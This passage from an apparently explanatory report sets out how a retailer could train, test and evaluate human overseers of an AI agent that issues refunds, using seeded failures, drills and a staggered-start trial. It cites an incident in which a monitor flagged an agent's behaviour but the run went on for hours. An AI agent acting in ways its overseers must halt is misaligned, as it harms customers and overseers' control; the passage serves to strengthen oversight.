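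The retailer hands this problem back to its engineers. A simple program can compare the two payment methods and block the refund whenever they differ, which is more reliable than adding the payment method to the screen. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI to build and test software, recommends using fixed checks like this instead of AI reviewers where possible, because fixed checks don't share an AI model's blind spots. These checks catch only the errors they were written for, so the overseers still have plenty of others to look for.

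### Choosing and preparing the overseers

The retailer recruits overseers from customer-service staff who have issued refunds by hand, and tests applicants on a sample of past refund requests. Bainbridge's argument about lost practice supports recruiting experienced staff, and so do some results from *Looks Fine to Me*. Beginner Python programmers fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact percentages mean little. Any overseer without refund experience issues refunds by hand for a week before the course, though a week is a guess at how long they need.

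Every overseer can hold an action or pause an agent without asking a manager. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that reviewers need expertise, time, evidence, authority and their organisation's protection to exercise independent judgment. The retailer therefore promises in writing that nobody will be penalised for a pause they can explain. It also requires a manager and an engineer to agree before restarting a paused agent, though this rule is a guess.

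Authority matters because noticing a problem doesn't stop it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident OpenAI disclosed in which a monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, but two and a half hours passed before anyone ended the run. An agent issuing refunds could do a lot of damage in that time.

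Two weeks before the course, the head of customer service tells the team that everyone, including managers, will take it. Training everyone avoids the remedial label that changed trainees' attitudes in Quiñones's experiment. She also explains that test results will decide what people practise and won't affect their pay. This might stop people who fear criticism from approving doubtful refunds, but that is a guess, since no study has tested it on overseers.

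### Eight hours of training and a later test

The course takes three sessions in one week, with a test a month later.

| Session | Activities | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 3 hours | A starting test; an explanation of how these agents fail; recordings of reviewers catching and missing errors | Some support for teaching specific weaknesses; Baldwin's study of good and bad examples |
| Wednesday, 3 hours | 40 simulated cases, one in five faulty, with feedback after every 20 | Berlin experiments on practice with failures; research on less frequent feedback; the share of faulty cases is a guess |
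| Friday, 2 hours | 20 cases, only one of them faulty; practice at pausing an agent while a manager demands speed | Research on stress-exposure training; the lower share of faulty cases is a guess |
| A month later, 1 hour | New cases, some with kinds of failure the course didn't cover | Research on skill decay and far transfer; the delay is a guess |

The simulated cases include every kind of failure in the first four objectives, because practice with one kind did little to help people with another in the Berlin experiments. They also include correct actions that look suspicious, such as a genuine approval from a manager with an unfamiliar name, so that trainees can't do well just by holding anything that looks odd.

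The trainer puts several correct cases between faulty ones, because overseers need to practise finding errors when nothing has recently put them on guard. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This evidence is weak because the 11 tasks involved only six people, but it suggests that an obvious failure may make people more careful only briefly.

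For refunds above a set amount (chosen by guesswork), trainees record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation, and they keep doing this at work. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* treats recording a decision first as a condition of effective review, and experiments have found that people defer less to AI advice if they judge the case first.

Feedback covers false alarms as well as misses, and shows which record would have settled each case. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* saw their results halfway through the study, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. The study had no comparison group that didn't see their results, so practice alone could explain the improvement.

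### Keeping the skill in use

After the course, the retailer inserts seeded failures into normal work, one per 100 actions. Each overseer gets about 1.5 a day, or 90 in a quarter of 60 working days, and learns straight after each decision that the case was a test. To protect customers, the software shows a complete recorded session and sends nothing to the payment system or the customer database. This method is based on threat image projection at airports, but the one-in-100 rate is a guess.

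Every three months, each overseer has a half-hour refresher on the kinds of failure they have gone longest without seeing. The interval comes from research on motor skills, so it is only a starting point. If the team does badly on the first faulty case of each refresher, the retailer shortens the interval.

Managers get their own training in how to respond to false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, each overseer raises three a day, and clearing them takes about 15 minutes in total. The manager thanks the overseer and explains what turned out to be true and which record would have shown it. Managers don't bring up individual false alarms in performance reviews, but they do look into a rate that stays far above the team's. Signal detection theory supports keeping the penalty for false alarms low, but the script for managers is a guess.

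Managers also look for overseers who raise too few alarms. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that someone who never overrides a system known to make errors is not reviewing it. The paper recommends recording how long people take to stop a system in drills, so the retailer runs a timed drill each quarter.

When the agents' model changes, engineers rerun the collection of past failures on the new version, and two overseers closely read 300 of its ordinary actions. At the old error rate, those 300 have a 90% chance of containing no serious error, so the overseers mainly look for changes in behaviour, such as a different way of summarising a customer's request. Everyone then gets a half-hour briefing and a new set of seeded failures. Endsley's advice to retrain people whenever the AI changes supports this, but the sample of 300 is a guess.

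### Four levels of evaluation

In 1959, Donald Kirkpatrick introduced the most widely used model for evaluating workplace training, according to Peck's *The Kirkpatrick Model*. The table applies the model's four levels to the retailer, using the definitions in Kirkpatrick Partners' *The New World Kirkpatrick Model* (2018).

| Level | What it covers | Measure at the retailer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
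| Reaction | Whether trainees find the course favourable, engaging and relevant | Questionnaire | Many trainees haven't met a serious error recently |
| Learning | The knowledge, skills, attitude, confidence and commitment they gain | Quiz and simulated cases | Trainees know it is a test |
| Behaviour | Whether they apply what they learned at work | Unannounced seeded failures | Seeded failures may be easier to spot than real ones |
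| Results | Whether the intended outcomes follow | Wrong refunds and harmed customers | Serious errors are rare, and some never come to light |

The last level matters most to the retailer but is hard to use. The team encounters about 36 serious errors a quarter. If training raised the share it caught from 60% to 80%, misses would fall from about 14 to 7, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

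Kraiger, Ford and Salas (1993), in *Application of Cognitive, Skill-Based, and Affective Theories of Learning Outcomes*, divided learning outcomes into three kinds. Cognitive outcomes include what people know and, according to the summary in KnowledgeJump's *Learning Concept Map*, how they direct their own thinking. Skill-based outcomes include linking separate steps into a routine and eventually doing it without conscious attention. Affective outcomes are changes in attitude and motivation.

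An overseer at the retailer might know that a customer's claim of approval is not proof (cognitive), be able to pause an agent without looking up the steps (skill-based), and be willing to hold a refund even when a manager is impatient (affective). A written quiz would mostly test knowledge. The drill and the simulated cases test skills, and the phone call from the manager gives some idea of whether the overseer is willing to hold the refund under pressure.

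Satisfaction with a course and quiz scores only weakly predict how people will do at work. *A Meta-Analysis of the Relations Among Training Criteria* (Alliger, Tannenbaum and colleagues, 1998) combined 111 correlations from 34 studies. Enjoyment of a course had a correlation of only 0.07 with later performance at work, and scores on a knowledge test straight after the course had a correlation of 0.11. Judgments of the course's usefulness and demonstrations of the skill each had a correlation of 0.18, which accounts for only about 3% of the variation in performance.

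Each of these figures rests on 3 to 16 correlations, and the studies were not about overseers. Part of the problem was that the measures often covered different things. When both measures stayed close to what the course taught, the average correlation was 0.16, compared with 0.04 when one of them did not. The retailer should therefore test people on cases that look like their work.

Quizzes probably predict even less for overseers, because people who are asked about fake approvals then know what to look for. People's confidence is a poor guide too. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 on 79% of the silent defects they failed to fix.

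More sophisticated tests of knowledge may not solve this. In *Measuring knowledge organization as a method for assessing learning during training*, students on a programming course came to relate its concepts more as an expert would, but their scores on this measure didn't predict their exam results 12 weeks later. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, treats the success rate of human review as something to measure or state as an assumption. The retailer can measure it with seeded failures.

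### What 20 seeded failures can show

After nearly three weeks, one overseer has seen 20 seeded failures and caught 18. Her hit rate is 90%, but with so few cases her true rate could be quite different. A standard way to calculate the range is the Wilson interval:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the share she caught (0.9), *n* is the number of cases (20), and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from about 70% to 97%, so she might miss anywhere between 3% and 30% of failures.

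A colleague who caught 14 of 20 looks much worse, but if the two were equally good, a gap at least this large would still occur about 24% of the time. The retailer shouldn't rank its overseers on such numbers, and it certainly shouldn't pay them by these scores. More cases narrow the interval:

| Seeded failures | Caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (one overseer, about three weeks) | 18 | 70–97% |
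| 90 (one overseer, one quarter) | 81 | 82–95% |
| 1,080 (whole team, one quarter) | 972 | 88–92% |

The team's interval is a little too narrow because the calculation treats all 1,080 cases as independent, even though some overseers are better than others. Splitting the results into four kinds of failure leaves each overseer with only 22 or 23 cases of each kind in a quarter, so the retailer should compare the kinds using the whole team's results.

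The retailer needs to report the false-alarm rate alongside the hit rate. The false-alarm rate is much easier to estimate, because each overseer reviews almost 9,000 correct actions a quarter.

### Objections to seeded failures

Overseers may learn to recognise the seeded failures without getting better at their job. For example, the fake customers might all have slightly odd names, or the recorded sessions might load faster than live ones. Pistillo and colleagues, who propose seeding flaws to test human reviewers at AI companies, warn that such tests plausibly overstate how well reviewers detect real flaws, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

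The retailer can check whether seeded failures are recognisable by mixing 20 of them with 20 real failures from old logs and asking people who haven't seen any of them to sort the seeded from the real. If they get far more than half right, the seeded failures are too easy to spot and need revising. To make them more realistic, the retailer can base most of them on real errors and have several people write the rest. Overseers who can't tell which cases are tests have to treat every case as a possible test, which is roughly how the retailer wants them to treat real cases.

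Seeded failures also raise the apparent error rate. At one in 100, they outnumber real serious errors by 30 to 1, so overseers will expect more errors and hold more actions. Overseers may also trust the agents less than they should, or dismiss a real emergency as another test. Telling them immediately after each test that the failure was seeded should help with trust, and a firm rule to treat every failure as real until the software marks it as a test should help with emergencies.

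The change in expectations is partly useful, because people miss more errors when errors are rare. But the hit rate applies only while the seeding continues. If the retailer stops seeding and still quotes the old rate, it will probably overstate the share of errors its overseers catch.

Time is the other objection. The team works about 5,040 hours a quarter, and the programme would use some of them as follows:

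| Cost each quarter | Hours |
|---|---|
| Reviewing 1,080 seeded failures | 50 |
| Writing 90 cases for everyone to see, at 20 minutes each | 30 |
| Refreshers | 6 |
| Clearing extra false alarms, if the rate rises from 1% to 2% | 90 |
| Total | 176 |

This is about 3.5% of the team's time, not counting the original course, and half of it goes on extra false alarms. At £20 an hour, that time costs £3,520. If the programme raises the share of serious errors caught from 60% to 80%, the team catches about seven more a quarter, at roughly £490 each. That is good value if a typical serious error exposes a customer's address to a stranger, but not if it costs the retailer a £30 refund.

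The retailer could make up the time by having people review fewer harmless actions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests letting a system take reversible actions within set limits and having people check a sample of them afterwards. An agent that corrects the spelling of a street name probably doesn't need approval every time.

Other industries have decided that such tests are worthwhile. Pistillo and colleagues report that US clinical laboratories must process samples whose known results are withheld from them, alongside real patients' samples, or face sanctions. They found no published test of this kind on the people who review AI agents' work inside the leading AI companies.

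### A staggered-start trial

If the retailer trained everyone at once and the hit rate rose, it couldn't tell whether the course had caused the rise. The agents might have changed, or the overseers might have improved through practice on seeded failures. Leaving half the team untrained would solve this, but those overseers would be less prepared until the trial ended.

In a staggered-start (stepped-wedge) trial, everyone takes the course, but start times are assigned at random. The retailer draws lots to divide its overseers into four groups of three. The trial has five four-week periods, with a training week after each of the first four, so it takes 24 weeks. All the overseers face seeded failures throughout the trial.

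| Group | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Untrained | Trained | Trained | Trained | Trained |
| B | Untrained | Untrained | Trained | Trained | Trained |
| C | Untrained | Untrained | Untrained | Trained | Trained |
| D | Untrained | Untrained | Untrained | Untrained | Trained |

In periods 2 to 4, some overseers have had the course and others haven't, though all are working with the same agents in the same season. Each overseer also provides a comparison with their own earlier results. A statistical model can combine the two:

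ln(*h*/(1 − *h*)) = overseer + period + *β* × trained

Here *h* is the chance of catching a seeded failure, and "trained" is 1 after the course and 0 before it. The overseer term allows for some people being better than others, and the period term allows for changes that affect everyone. With those differences accounted for, *β* estimates the effect of the course. The retailer would fit the same model to false alarms, because a course that only made people more suspicious would raise both the catch rate and the false alarm rate.

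Each overseer gets 30 seeded failures per period, so the trial produces 1,800 results, half of them from trained people. It would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate of about 11 percentage points, say from 60% to 71%, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller rise. This calculation is approximate and assumes that each person's ability is otherwise steady between periods. A smaller benefit could still be worth having, so an unclear result wouldn't prove that the course had failed.

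The trial can also distinguish between applying the training and generalising it. Salas and Cannon-Bowers describe a procedure by Haccoun and Hamtiaux that compares improvement on material a course covered with improvement on material it left out. The retailer could leave two kinds of failure out of the course but include them among the seeded cases. If overseers improved only on the kinds they had studied, they would be applying the training without generalising it. If they also improved on the omitted kinds, without raising more false alarms, that would suggest far transfer.

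Maintenance is harder to measure because every seeded failure also gives people practice. The retailer could teach one kind of failure but keep it out of live work until period 5. By then, at least 15 weeks would have passed since group A took the course, and group D would have just finished it. With three people in each group, only a very large loss of skill would show up.

Trained overseers may also tell untrained colleagues what they learned, which is good for the retailer but makes the course look less effective. Grouping people by shift would reduce this, though the shifts might differ in other ways. Updating the agents halfway through would be a bigger problem, because the groups already trained would have learned about the old version. The retailer should postpone the update if it safely can, or analyse the results from before and after it separately.

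Dhanorkar and colleagues note that controlled studies of oversight have mostly used artificial checking tasks, so even a small trial in a real workplace would add useful evidence. A larger trial would be better. Four retailers using the same agents could run one together, and with 48 overseers in all they could detect an improvement as small as about 6 percentage points.
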